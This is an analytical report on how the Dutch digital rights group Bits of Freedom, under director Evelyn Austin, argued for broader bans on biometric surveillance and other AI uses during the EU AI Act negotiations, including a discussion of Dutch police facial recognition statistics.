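# Evelyn Austin and Bits of Freedom on the EU AI Act and its prohibitions

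## Background: Evelyn Austin, Bits of Freedom and the EU's draft AI law

Evelyn Austin is the executive director of Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation in Amsterdam. She took up the post in September 2019, about a year and a half before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people and forbids a few of them outright. While the EU institutions negotiated the law, Bits of Freedom argued that it forbade too few uses and allowed too many exceptions. Its main concern was biometric surveillance, the use of cameras and software to recognise, sort or single out people by their faces or other bodily features. It had reached that view by January 2020, before there was a draft law.

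### Austin and her organisation

Austin joined Bits of Freedom in 2014 and became its director on 23 September 2019. According to Bits of Freedom's *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019), she had previously worked there as "movement builder". She ran three editions of the Big Brother Awards, an annual prize for the worst violators of privacy, produced a podcast and helped the group of regular volunteers grow to 750. Her public work in those years concerned online platforms more than cameras. She challenged, for example, YouTube's blocking of a Dutch women's rights organisation and Facebook's statements to the Dutch parliament about election manipulation. Her predecessor, Hans de Zwart, stayed until 1 January 2020 to hand over. According to her profile on the Bits of Freedom website, she is responsible for strategy, staff and operational leadership. Since 2025 she has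 shared the management with a business director, Nico Voskamp.

Bits of Freedom was founded in 1999 and had fourteen staff in 2023. It lobbies, campaigns and goes to court, in the Netherlands and in Brussels. It accepts no money from governments or Big Tech. Bits of Freedom's *Jaarrekening 2025* (2026), its annual accounts, puts income for 2025 at about €1.82 million. Foundations and other non-profit bodies gave 59 per cent of that, individuals 26 per cent and companies 3 per cent, and project grants made up most of the remainder. The organisation wants at least a third of its income to come from individuals, but it expects their share to fall to 18 per cent within five years. Bits of Freedom's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Dutch Adessium Foundation among the foundations that paid the organisation's core costs in 2023, the decisive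 year of the AI Act negotiations.

Bits of Freedom does much of its work on EU law through European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations that it helped to found. At EDRi, Sarah Chander led the work on the AI Act and Ella Jakubowska the work on biometric data, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. Bits of Freedom and EDRi are two of the 22 organisations that lead Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign whose single demand is a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The campaign defines this as the indiscriminate recording of biometric data from people in streets, parks, stations, shops or sports venues. The definition covers voice and gait as well as faces, and recording by companies as well as the police.

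Bits of Freedom reserved prohibition for uses of AI that it thought no safeguard could fix. For automated decisions, such as those in which the Dutch tax authorities wronged thousands of people with discriminatory algorithms, its *Artificial intelligence* calls for safeguards instead, namely explanations that people can check and a regulator with enough resources to act.

### Who speaks for Bits of Freedom

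Austin directed the organisation throughout the negotiations, but its texts on the AI Act either carry other people's names or have no named author. Its 2021 position papers carry the names of two policy advisers, Nadia Benaissa and Lotte Houwing. Houwing also spoke for the organisation on facial recognition, a subject in which she had a personal stake. Bits of Freedom's *DPA acts on our tip about illegal facial recognition database* (2024) reports that she asked the American company Clearview AI what it held on her and learned that she was in its database of faces scraped from the internet. Bits of Freedom's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need* (2022) is among the texts with no named author. The prefaces to the annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are signed by the organisation, not by Austin.

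No interview, panel talk, opinion piece or newsletter introduction in which Austin discusses the AI Act has come to light, though conference recordings and the Dutch press may contain some. She introduces Bits of Freedom's monthly English newsletter under her own name, and one of those introductions covers a related subject without mentioning the Act. In *The Dutch police has to show restraint, but seems to be unable* (2026), she criticised the Dutch police for using facial recognition when they should not, for keeping faces in their databases that do not belong there, and for a crime prediction system that makes suspects of innocent people. She wrote that new surveillance powers should be as limited as possible, but that legal limits will work only if daily police practice changes too, and she called for "a culture of restraint".

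It is fair to say that Austin was responsible for a strategy that put staff and money into the campaign for a ban. Individual arguments should be attributed to whoever signed them, or to Bits of Freedom if they were unsigned.

### The argument against a moratorium, January 2020

The argument for a ban began as a disagreement among allies. In January 2020, many organisations were calling for a moratorium (a temporary halt) on face surveillance. At PrivacyCamp, an annual meeting of digital rights groups, Bits of Freedom told other campaigners and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, that this was a mistake. Bits of Freedom's *We need to be bolder*, which has no named author, gives the reasons.

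Supporters of a moratorium usually argued that nobody had shown face surveillance to be necessary, that the technology was inaccurate and biased, and that no regulatory framework existed for it. Bits of Freedom called these arguments valid but doubted they would succeed. On necessity, it observed that governments had introduced many surveillance measures without making a good case that they were necessary, let alone proving it.

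Its reply on accuracy matters more for what came later. Suppose a system misidentifies one passer-by in a hundred, and people with dark skin more often than others. That is a good reason to switch it off, but a campaign based on error rates would have no argument left once engineers reduced them to a level that politicians accept. Bits of Freedom added that face surveillance may be a technology that "becomes more dangerous, the better it works". An unreliable system harms the people it mistakes for somebody else, while a reliable one can follow everyone. This is the best step in the argument, because the objection to being followed holds whether or not accuracy improves.

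Bits of Freedom objected that the call for a regulatory framework suggests the law is unclear. In its view, the law was perfectly clear, but enforcement was missing. It argued that face surveillance of public space requires processing biometric data on a mass scale, and that the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leave no room for that.

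Here the organisation overstated the law. The GDPR does forbid, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify people, and the exception for consent is hard to use in a street. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* explains that someone who has to cross a square to get anywhere cannot freely agree to the cameras on it. But police work falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which allows the processing of biometric data where it is strictly necessary, has a basis in law and comes with safeguards. One can argue that scanning a crowd never meets that standard, but the January 2020 text presents this interpretation as a settled rule. Two years later Bits of Freedom acknowledged that the existing rules were less restrictive for law enforcement, and that some member states had legislation building on this.

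Bits of Freedom then argued against a moratorium on the grounds that delay favours the other side. It said that people get used to the technology, companies find a product that sells, and lobbyists start work. Meanwhile, campaigners must keep mobilising the public until people grow tired and stop believing that their voice counts. The organisation gave no example of a moratorium that had ended this way, so readers can judge the claim only by how plausible it is.

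Bits of Freedom wanted a permanent ban because it held that no weighing of interests could make the infringement proportionate, since people cannot avoid entering public space or showing their faces there. By its figures, the databases already included half of all adults in the United States and one in twelve in the Netherlands. It also expected function creep, the gradual spread of a tool beyond the purpose that justified it, to happen in two ways. First, a power confined to terrorism can widen because governments decide who counts as a terrorist or an extremist. Some, including the Dutch government, had put non-violent citizens' groups in that class when they wanted more power to watch them. Second, once a database exists, other agencies ask for access and combine it with their own, often in the name of fighting fraud.

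There is also a good case for a moratorium. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation that helps to lead Reclaim Your Face, describes a moratorium as room for debate, in which a society can study a technology's effects, find out whether anyone can mitigate the harm and test whether the safeguards are adequate. A pause is also easier for politicians to support, because they need only concede that there is not yet enough evidence. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the technology. People who call for a pause can still call for a ban later. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had called for a moratorium, and after the Commission published its proposal he said that a ban was necessary, as reported in Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*.

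The EU never adopted a moratorium, and the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. The technology therefore had those years to become normalised anyway, with no halt on its use. Bits of Freedom reported in its review of 2023 that facial recognition was spreading, and that the Dutch military police had used it to identify people at a climate protest. A moratorium would have covered those years if governments had respected it. The organisation's own remedy, enforcement of existing law, would have covered them too, but it depended on regulators who had not yet acted. The two positions differ mostly in their guess about whether, politically, a temporary halt tends to become a ban or expire.

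### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its draft AI law on 21 April 2021, so the argument was now about a specific legal text. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for the three institutions settle one text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Because each government has a voice in the Council, an organisation like Bits of Freedom can influence EU law from The Hague as well as from Brussels, and it met policymakers in both cities.

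The Commission sorted AI uses into four risk categories. The highest was a short list of prohibited practices. The second covered high-risk systems, which providers could sell only if they met requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For certain other systems, such as chatbots, people had to be told that they were dealing with AI. Everything else remained largely unregulated. The category mattered a great deal because high-risk systems were still allowed if they met the conditions.

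Article 5 of the proposal contained the prohibitions. It would have banned four practices:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, with the same kind of effect;
- social scoring by or for public authorities, where a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to unjustified treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated setting;
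- real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, which means comparing the faces or other features of people with a database as cameras film them.

Only the ban on real-time identification came with a list of exceptions. Police could still use the technology to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They could also use it to find or identify suspects in serious crimes, defined as those on the European arrest warrant list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list has 32 entries, from terrorism and murder to fraud and product piracy. A member state that wanted to use the exceptions would have to pass a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority would have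 to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases.

These exceptions look like the purposes that Bits of Freedom expected to expand in its January 2020 text. The last exception was already broad, given the length of the list. The January text did not consider how prior approval by a judge might limit such expansion, a safeguard the Commission relied on.

The ban also did not cover retrospective identification, in which police search stored footage later, or the use of facial recognition by companies and by local authorities outside law enforcement. Where the Commission did not prohibit remote biometric identification, it classed it as high-risk. For most systems said to read emotions or sort people by bodily features, it proposed only that the people concerned be notified. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed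 the treatment of those systems, and the weakness of Article 5 in general, among the proposal's main faults. Zulehner (2024), writing about the adopted law, however, noted that most facial recognition falls in the high-risk category and judged that, even without an outright ban, the Act would probably show its full potential in the years after its entry into force.

The campaign also carried a risk, because if face surveillance was already illegal, a new law with a limited ban might make matters worse. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*, the law professor Lilian Edwards warned in an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that a uniform EU rule with gaps could displace stronger protection under national and data protection law. Depending on their wording, the exceptions could therefore weaken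 the existing law that Bits of Freedom had asked in 2020 to have enforced, as well as narrow the new ban.

EDRi published its reaction, *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), on the day of the proposal. The network called the police ban a step in the right direction, but objected to its exceptions and asked the European Parliament for a complete ban on AI uses incompatible with fundamental rights. Houwing, speaking for Bits of Freedom in the same piece, repeated the point from the PrivacyCamp text that people have only one face and cannot swap it or leave it at home.

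## 2021 to early 2022: the demand for bans without exceptions

Six weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Bits of Freedom sent its objections to the Dutch ministries responsible for the file, those of the Interior, Justice and Economic Affairs. In this letter of 4 June, which Benaissa and Houwing signed, Bits of Freedom (2021) agreed with the Commission that some uses of AI are too dangerous to allow, whatever their benefits. But it argued that the bans in Article 5 were not real bans, because they were narrowly worded and had many exceptions. It wanted the EU to forbid manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and biometric surveillance of public space "zonder mitsen of maren", without ifs or buts. In a paper of 5 August to the members of the Commission, Bits of Freedom (2021) made largely the same case in English, but dropped one objection and added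 another.

### Manipulation and social scoring

The Commission's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people applied only where physical or psychological harm was at least likely. Bits of Freedom objected that this condition made manipulation sound harmless until it injured someone. It considered manipulation itself a serious infringement of fundamental rights. For example, an app might work out when a lonely pensioner is least able to refuse and offer a subscription at that moment. The pensioner would lose money and some control over the decision, but might suffer no diagnosable harm. The Commission's ban would probably not cover the app, though consumer law might.

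Bits of Freedom also thought it unreasonable to expect people subjected to an AI system to prove harm, because they know little about the system and may be vulnerable. In August it said that gathering such evidence was extremely difficult, if not impossible, for individuals.

Bits of Freedom wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities, and to apply whether or not a score led to unfair treatment. It wrote that people should be able to develop freely, without fear that departing from a norm set by a government or a company will decide how trustworthy they seem. A ban that applied only when a score led to unfair treatment would not remove that fear, because people who know they are being scored will change their behaviour before anyone treats them unfairly. It makes little difference to them whether a tax office or a platform is scoring them.

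The scope of a ban without conditions depends entirely on its definition, and Bits of Freedom did not offer one. Banks track repayments, insurers track claims, and both attach consequences to what they find. Taken literally, the ban demanded in the June letter would cover credit scoring, which the Commission intended to allow as a high-risk use.

### The limits of the biometric ban

Bits of Freedom welcomed the Commission's view that biometric surveillance could justify a ban, but across the two texts it criticized five limits of that ban.

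- **Identification only.** The ban covered systems that establish who somebody is. It did not cover systems that sort passers-by by their features, or that single out one person and follow them without ever learning a name.
- **Real-time only.** In June, Bits of Freedom wrote that the difference between live and not live could be anything from a millisecond to a month. In August it added that the distinction was irrelevant to fundamental rights, and that it freed retrospective systems from the safeguards attached to live ones.
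- **Police only.** Companies were also infringing people's rights on a large scale, and the Commission was missing a chance to reinforce the GDPR.
- **Online spaces left out.** The draft did not count the internet as publicly accessible space. Bits of Freedom raised this only in August. It feared that companies could go on scraping photographs from social media to build commercial face databases, and wanted the ban to cover such data.
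- **"Prior knowledge".** The draft defined remote identification as a search in which the user, meaning the organisation operating the system, does not know beforehand whether the person will be there. Bits of Freedom called this wording imprecise and open to abuse. It raised the point only in June.

The last of these concerns the absence of prior knowledge, which the consultancy EY lists among the features that define identification. EY notes that the ban does not cover verification, where a system only confirms that people are who they claim to be. That distinction is sensible, but police with a tip that a suspect will attend a demonstration could claim prior knowledge and argue that the ban did not apply, even though their cameras would scan everybody else in the square. Bits of Freedom gave no reason for dropping the objection in August.

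Its complaint about delays was weaker, because the draft's definition of "real-time" already included short delays so that people couldn't evade the ban by waiting a few seconds. But the definition set no maximum delay, so the boundary was uncertain.

In the August paper, Bits of Freedom also argued that the exceptions, taken together, would guarantee the availability of surveillance infrastructure and might even encourage its use. A police force that may search a crowd for a missing child needs cameras and software that can search it for anyone. A judge's approval limits how the police use the equipment, but they will already have bought and installed it. Bits of Freedom also thought that terms such as "potential" victim and "preventive" use left it too unclear where police powers end.

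### Below the high-risk line

Both texts accepted that high-risk systems need stricter rules, but objected that the Commission had reserved nearly all its effective rules for them. In the June letter, Bits of Freedom argued that a system outside the definition of high risk can turn out to have a large effect in practice, and that a system with a low or medium risk still poses some risk. It asked for binding measures for systems not classed as high-risk, but did not say which measures or give an example of a system that the stricter rules would miss.

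Car insurance is one example. In Italy, 54 per cent of people who took out car or motorbike insurance in 2022 consulted a comparison website, according to *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of that market. An earlier audit, from 2021, had found that drivers' gender and birthplace influenced the prices they were quoted, despite rules against discrimination. A driver who needs a car to get to work could therefore pay more because of where she was born. The Commission's proposal defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical methods, so the pricing software would probably count as AI. But the proposal did not ban the software or list insurance as high-risk. Nobody had to tell the driver it was being used, because it was neither a chatbot nor a system that reads emotions. The insurer could sign a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal did not require it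 to check its data for bias, document the system or enter it in the EU's public database.

The driver could still rely on discrimination law, but she would first have to discover the pattern, and researchers needed an audit to do that.

The Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk requirements would cost developers about €10,000 per system, and the Dutch government expected the cost to be higher. The government also warned that the definition of AI could cover practically every algorithmic information system. Extending the full requirements to all of them would be expensive, so the cost of Bits of Freedom's proposal depends heavily on which measures it had in mind.

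Article 13 of the proposal required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Bits of Freedom replied that an organisation can interpret a result without being able to tell whether it is correct or lawful. It wanted the law to ensure that both organisations and the people affected could check this. Where adequate checks were impossible, it wrote in June, organisations should not use AI for decisions that affect people's lives. This amounts to a further, conditional ban, potentially much wider than any in Article 5.

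In August, Bits of Freedom claimed that the proposal would leave people with less protection than the GDPR and national law gave them, citing the duty of Dutch public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. That claim goes too far, because the proposal did not abolish existing rights to an explanation, even though it added no new one.

### The joint statement of November 2021

Bits of Freedom was one of 114 civil society organisations that signed *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement of 30 November 2021. It was also one of the ten drafters, alongside EDRi, Access Now and others, and the statement contains most of what it had asked for over the summer. The signatories wanted to remove the harm threshold, extend the social scoring ban to companies, and ban remote biometric identification by anyone, live or retrospective, without exceptions.

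They were more precise about social scoring, naming the phrases to delete, among them the references to "trustworthiness" and a "single score". They also asked for specific safeguards instead of a general ability to check decisions: a right to a clear explanation, a right not to be subject to AI that breaks the Act, and a way for public interest organisations to file complaints. They wanted organisations to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before deploying them.

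The list of bans was longer too. It included emotion recognition, which neither of Bits of Freedom's own papers had mentioned by name, as well as predictive policing, sorting people by sensitive characteristics and certain kinds of profiling in migration.

On the blind spots, however, the coalition asked for less. It wanted to make the risk categories easier to update and to add insurance and healthcare to the high-risk list. For systems below the high-risk threshold, it proposed mainly accessibility and environmental transparency rules, and only "encouraged" preliminary risk assessments. The statement does not include the demand about online spaces and scraping. This doesn't necessarily mean that Bits of Freedom had dropped the demand, since EDRi (2021) described the statement as a baseline and noted that some signatories held more extensive positions.

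### The Dutch government's "no, unless"

The Dutch government had sent parliament its first assessment, the *Fiche* (2021), on 31 May 2021, four days before Bits of Freedom wrote to the ministries. The cabinet welcomed the proposal but found the wording of the bans unclear. It agreed that real-time identification was a very serious infringement and that the law should restrict it as far as possible, but could imagine a limited number of future cases in which the police would need it. The cabinet also noted that the proposal gave citizens no new rights, and thought that these belonged in other legislation, such as consumer law.

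Members of the lower house then asked many of the questions that Bits of Freedom had raised. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) contains the ministers' answers from October 2021. On the burden of proof, the ministers explained that a public authority would enforce the ban, so the authority would have to prove a breach, and that it would only need to show that harm was likely. This answers the objection as Bits of Freedom had put it, because victims would not have to prove anything to get a company fined. Detection remains a problem, because an authority can act only on manipulation it knows about, and the proposal gave victims no procedure for complaining to it.

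In *Reactie op Rathenau Instituut*, the ministers Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues (2021) replied to the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that studies technology and society. They agreed that groups other than children and disabled people deserved protection against exploitation, but had not yet decided about social scoring by companies. On biometrics, they said that the exceptions for the police were clearly defined and that a general ban was neither necessary nor desirable.

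The cabinet gave its reasons a few days later, in response to the EU's data protection authorities. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the board of national regulators (EDPB) and the EU's own supervisor (EDPS) had called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public space, in any context (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). They also wanted to ban every type of social scoring, including by companies. Bits of Freedom's position therefore had support among regulators.

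In the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers voor Rechtsbescherming en van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), the cabinet rejected an absolute ban, arguing that it did not fit how fundamental rights work. Under the rule of "no, unless", the state may infringe privacy if a law provides for it, the infringement is necessary and proportionate, and no milder means would do. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on torture, are rare, and an absolute ban would rule out lawful uses along with unlawful ones.

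This is a fair description of privacy law, but legislators can also do the weighing once, for a whole class of cases, and conclude that the answer is always no. The cabinet itself accepted that a ban could be useful against systems that are unlawful or undesirable by nature, and Bits of Freedom believed that face surveillance of public space belonged in that category. So the two sides disagreed less about legal method than about whether scanning a crowd can ever be proportionate. The cabinet thought it sometimes could, but described no case in detail.

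### The Senate's questions and the Commission's reply

On 5 November 2021 the Dutch Senate's committee for Justice and Security wrote to the Commission. Bits of Freedom later presented the letter as the Senate sharing its concerns, which overstates the support. The Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de voorzitter van de vaste commissie voor Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021) contains questions from members of GroenLinks, the green party, joined by the Labour and Socialist members, rather than a position of the whole Senate.

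The members asked why direct harm should be required, when AI can damage society without injuring any one person. They also asked whether face recognition with a delay of ten seconds would escape the ban, and requested a complete list of companies that had lobbied for looser biometric rules, with dates.

Šefčovič and Breton (2022) replied for the Commission on 5 February 2022 in *Brief van vicevoorzitter Šefčovič van de Europese Commissie en lid Breton*. They supplied no list of lobbyists. They made clear that "real-time" includes short delays, so that nobody can circumvent the ban. They defended limiting the social scoring ban to public authorities, whose systems often affect the entire population, but said that Parliament and the Council could consider extending it to companies, as Bits of Freedom had demanded.

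The Commission kept the harm threshold. It wanted legal certainty for businesses and meant to address only risks specific to AI that other laws did not cover. For other risks, it pointed to consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which was then still a proposal. To address the burden of proof, it announced a revision of product liability rules. Such rules help people claim compensation, but the Commission did not answer the objection that manipulation is wrong even when it causes no injury.

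Šefčovič and Breton defended the narrow biometric ban by arguing that live identification carries heightened risks, because its consequences are immediate and there is little opportunity to check or correct a match. They said national regulators were already enforcing the GDPR's prohibition against companies, while police use under the three exceptions would require judicial approval and be limited in time and place. They added that Article 5 itself did not authorise anything, since each country would still need its own law.

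The point about companies is good, but it is hard to reconcile with Bits of Freedom's claim in 2020 that the law was already clear and only enforcement was missing. If the law was already clear, a second ban would mainly add heavier penalties and remove the GDPR's exceptions. The point about national laws is also true, but leaving the decision to national parliaments does not show that the exceptions are safe.

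The Commission did little about the blind spots. It could quickly add systems to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas already on it; adding any others would require a change to the law. One of those areas was access to essential private services, which might have covered the Italian driver's insurance if read generously, although the joint statement had asked for a separate heading. For people's rights against AI decisions, the Commission relied on existing law and regulators' access to information. It did not address scraping or the "prior knowledge" wording because the senators had not asked about them.

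### Emotion recognition

The Commission had also explained that it did not prohibit other biometric systems outright because it preferred to balance their benefits against their risks. It said emotion recognition could help blind or autistic people and warn drivers who were getting tired. Systems that categorise people could check the age of children playing games or help investigators classify images of child sexual abuse.

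Bits of Freedom replied on 24 February 2022 in *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need for a better AI Act*. It conceded that common rules for police across the EU had some merit. But it found the Commission's list of benefits "deeply questionable" and complained that the Commission had left out the well-established risks to human rights.

It objects that emotion recognition systems make many errors, particularly with the faces of people of colour, and that there is no credible scientific basis for inferring emotions from a face. The software is built on the assumption that everyone expresses feelings in the same way and that an expression always means the same thing, but both vary between cultures and surroundings.

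Bits of Freedom had warned its allies two years earlier about arguments like the claim about errors, because better engineering can defeat them. The scientific claim is less vulnerable to this, because if a frown does not reliably indicate anger, a more accurate frown detector is no better at detecting anger. But the scientific claim counts only against systems that infer feelings. It does not count against two of the Commission's examples, detecting tiredness at the wheel and estimating a player's age, because tiredness is a physical state and estimating age involves no emotion. Bits of Freedom offered only a rhetorical question against age checks, asking whether biometrics is really how we want to protect children.

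A ban could have allowed some of the Commission's examples. The data protection authorities had proposed a ban with an exception for medical and research purposes, which might cover an aid for an autistic person. The Dutch cabinet thought even that version too loosely defined, but it saw a gap in the rules. Outside policing, migration and border control, emotion recognition as such was not high-risk. It also did not always involve biometric data as the GDPR defines it, so the GDPR's strictest prohibition did not always apply. The cabinet was willing to consider extra conditions or a narrower ban.

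In April 2022 the European Parliament's lead committees published their draft report on the Act. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now welcomed a new right to complain and a ban on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes, both of which the joint statement had called for. The draft did not ban emotion recognition, and it kept the exceptions for live face recognition.

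## 2022 and 2023: the campaign against narrow bans and exemptions for police and migration authorities

The lead committees' draft still contained the police exceptions, so the campaign turned to the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who could amend it. On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations, including Bits of Freedom, sent them an open letter, which ARTICLE 19 (2022) published. The organisations repeated the November 2021 joint statement's demand for a ban without exceptions on remote biometric identification. They argued that the Commission's ban was so narrow that it practically gave a legal basis to practices that data protection law already forbade.

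The letter also proposed a better definition, under which a system would count as remote if its cameras stood far enough away to scan several people, some of whom might not know about it. This would have closed the "prior knowledge" gap that Bits of Freedom had pointed out in June 2021, because the test doesn't depend on whether the police expect a suspect to turn up. Unlocking a phone or using a passport gate would stay legal. The letter asked only that the law "properly address the risks" of emotion recognition, although the joint statement had demanded a ban.

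In guidelines on police use of facial recognition that same month, the EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, repeated its call for a wider ban. Bits of Freedom welcomed the guidelines in *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning*. The board opposed police use of databases built by collecting faces indiscriminately, such as Clearview AI's. It also wrote that recognising people afterwards is not necessarily less intrusive than recognising them live.

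### The speech of 8 November 2022

From 6 to 9 November 2022, the Reclaim Your Face campaign brought more than twenty activists to Brussels. According to EDRi's *Reclaim Your Face movement gathered in Brussels* (2022), they held over fifteen meetings with legislators from Parliament and the Council. They also delivered a letter from 24 organisations urging the German government to keep its promise to support a ban. On 8 November, ten MEPs from four political groups hosted a meeting in Parliament at which five organisations spoke.

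Bits of Freedom published its speech at the meeting as *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential*, without naming the speaker. Patrick Breyer, the German MEP who moderated the meeting, listed the speeches and their times in the recording in *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, but he also named only the organisations. There is no evidence that Austin gave the speech, so its arguments can only be attributed to Bits of Freedom.

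In the speech, Bits of Freedom attacked the ban's limit to real-time identification, first arguing that the term was too vague to decide what the police may do. Viewers still call a tennis match live when it is broadcast fifty seconds late, for example, but technologists could reasonably disagree. This vagueness is a minor problem, because legislators could have removed it by setting a maximum delay, such as 24 hours, and older footage would have remained just as open to searches.

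Bits of Freedom also argued that the limit would give police a reason to record and store more footage, because they would be barred from searching a crowd live but allowed to search the recording later. This is plausible, but the speech included no example, and data protection law restricts how long anyone may keep footage.

Its main argument concerned what police can do with stored footage. A live system compares passers-by with a list of people the police already want to find. With recordings, police can pick a person afterwards and search earlier footage for them, even if nobody suspected them when they were filmed. The speech gave the examples of finding out how many other demonstrations an arrested protester had attended in the past month and which other sources a journalist had spoken to. In its February 2022 text, Bits of Freedom had warned that such searches could cover months or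 years and expose whistle-blowers. In a letter to the Dutch lower house that April, *Schriftelijke inbreng kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022), it added that retrospective identification makes every ordinary camera a potential facial recognition camera.

The February text also named the risk that someone could tamper with the images before the search. Tampering matters to a defendant, but the risk applies to all video evidence and engineers can reduce it, so it justifies safeguards rather than a permanent ban.

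The Commission was right that live matches leave little time for checks. An officer who relies on a false live match may stop the wrong person within seconds, whereas a search of recordings leaves time to find the mistake. But extra time does not protect a protester whom the software has identified correctly. The Commission's reasoning supports stricter checks on live systems but does not address the objection to searching somebody's past.

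### CATCH

Bits of Freedom used CATCH, a facial recognition system that the Dutch police launched in 2016, as its example. According to the speech, the criminal database held the faces of over 1.5 million people in December 2021, and the police's migrant database held another 6.5 million pictures. The police ran about 1,000 searches a year and found a match in about 10 per cent of them.

The police's own figures, in *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2021*, largely match those in the speech, with 1,579,149 suspects and convicted people in the criminal database. However, the speech understated the number of pictures, because its figure of 6.5 million is a count of people. NL Times' *Millions of passport photos of innocent foreigners in face database* (2023) reported eight million photos of at least 6.5 million people.

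To use CATCH, an investigator submits an image of an unknown suspect. If an expert finds the image good enough, the software lists the most similar faces in the database and the expert compares them with the image. Two more experts independently check any possible match. The police treat the result as a lead, not as proof of identity.

The speech's figures work out to about 100 leads a year. In 2021, Dutch investigations produced 104 leads, one for roughly every 15,000 people in the criminal database. This ratio does not prove that the database is disproportionate, because the state also keeps the photographs to establish the identity of suspects and convicts.

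A match rate of 10 per cent also does not show whether CATCH is useful. A search can fail because the person is not in the database, and in 2021 the experts rejected 31 per cent of the images as unsuitable. The figures do not show how many matches were correct, how many led to a conviction, or how many suspects the police could have found by other means. The police use CATCH for both murder and shoplifting, and a hundred leads might be a lot in murder cases but very few in shoplifting cases.

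Bits of Freedom complained that the police could not answer these questions and called this "a textbook example of disproportionality". The complaint is fair, since the state has to justify infringing privacy. But the evidence does not establish disproportionality, because it leaves the benefit unknown rather than showing that it is small.

The argument based on the match rate also held only briefly. The table shows the results for Dutch investigations. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Politie's *Jaarcijfers 2022* (2023) and *Jaarcijfers 2023*, and the 2024 figures come from *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

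| Year | Images submitted | Suitable | Matches | Share of submitted | Share of suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,046 | 843 | 112 | 11% | 13% |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 913 | 104 | 8% | 11% |
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 12% | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 25% | 41% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 25% | 56% |

Security Management attributes the improvement to a new algorithm that the police introduced at the end of 2023, but the algorithm cannot explain most of it because the rate had already doubled during that year. In 2024 the experts accepted a smaller share of the images, so stricter selection may account for some of that year's rise. One submitted image in four now produces a lead. Bits of Freedom had used the kind of argument it had warned its allies against in 2020. The criminal database shrank from 1,624,117 people to 868,900 during 2023.

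CATCH also differs from the searches that the speech warned about, because the police use it to look for the name of an unknown person, not to search recordings of past demonstrations for a protester they already know. In Security Management's *Politie spoort verdachten op gezichtsherkenning*, the police's John Riemen said that officers may not simply run images of groups through the system, only images that show a suspect. The police also say they never use it live. CATCH is therefore evidence that the police have the faces and the software, but not that they reconstruct people's movements.

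The migrant database is more troubling because people from outside the EU enter it when they apply for study, work or asylum, whereas a Dutch citizen enters the criminal database after becoming a suspect. DutchNews.nl's *Expats, foreign students* (2023) reported that migrants are added without their knowledge. The government told the Eerste Kamer that, after the Paris attacks of 2015, it had made the database's photographs available for criminal investigations. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, was critical.

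A minister told the Tweede Kamer that the police need written permission from an investigating judge for a search, and that the crime must be serious enough for pre-trial detention. The police must also have reason to think the suspect is a foreigner, have reached a dead end, or need a quick result. These conditions limit the number of searches but not the number of people in the database, so an innocent foreign student still runs a risk of a false match that an innocent Dutch student does not.

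### The governments' case for exceptions

The police case for CATCH, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, is that nobody can compare such large numbers of faces by hand, and that the software gives investigators a quicker lead and a better chance of finding a suspect. Asked for statistical evidence that the database was necessary, the responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer that searches in 2018 had produced a lead in just over 8 per cent of cases. Three years later Bits of Freedom cited almost the same percentage as a sign that the system had not proved its worth, but neither side could say what happened after a match.

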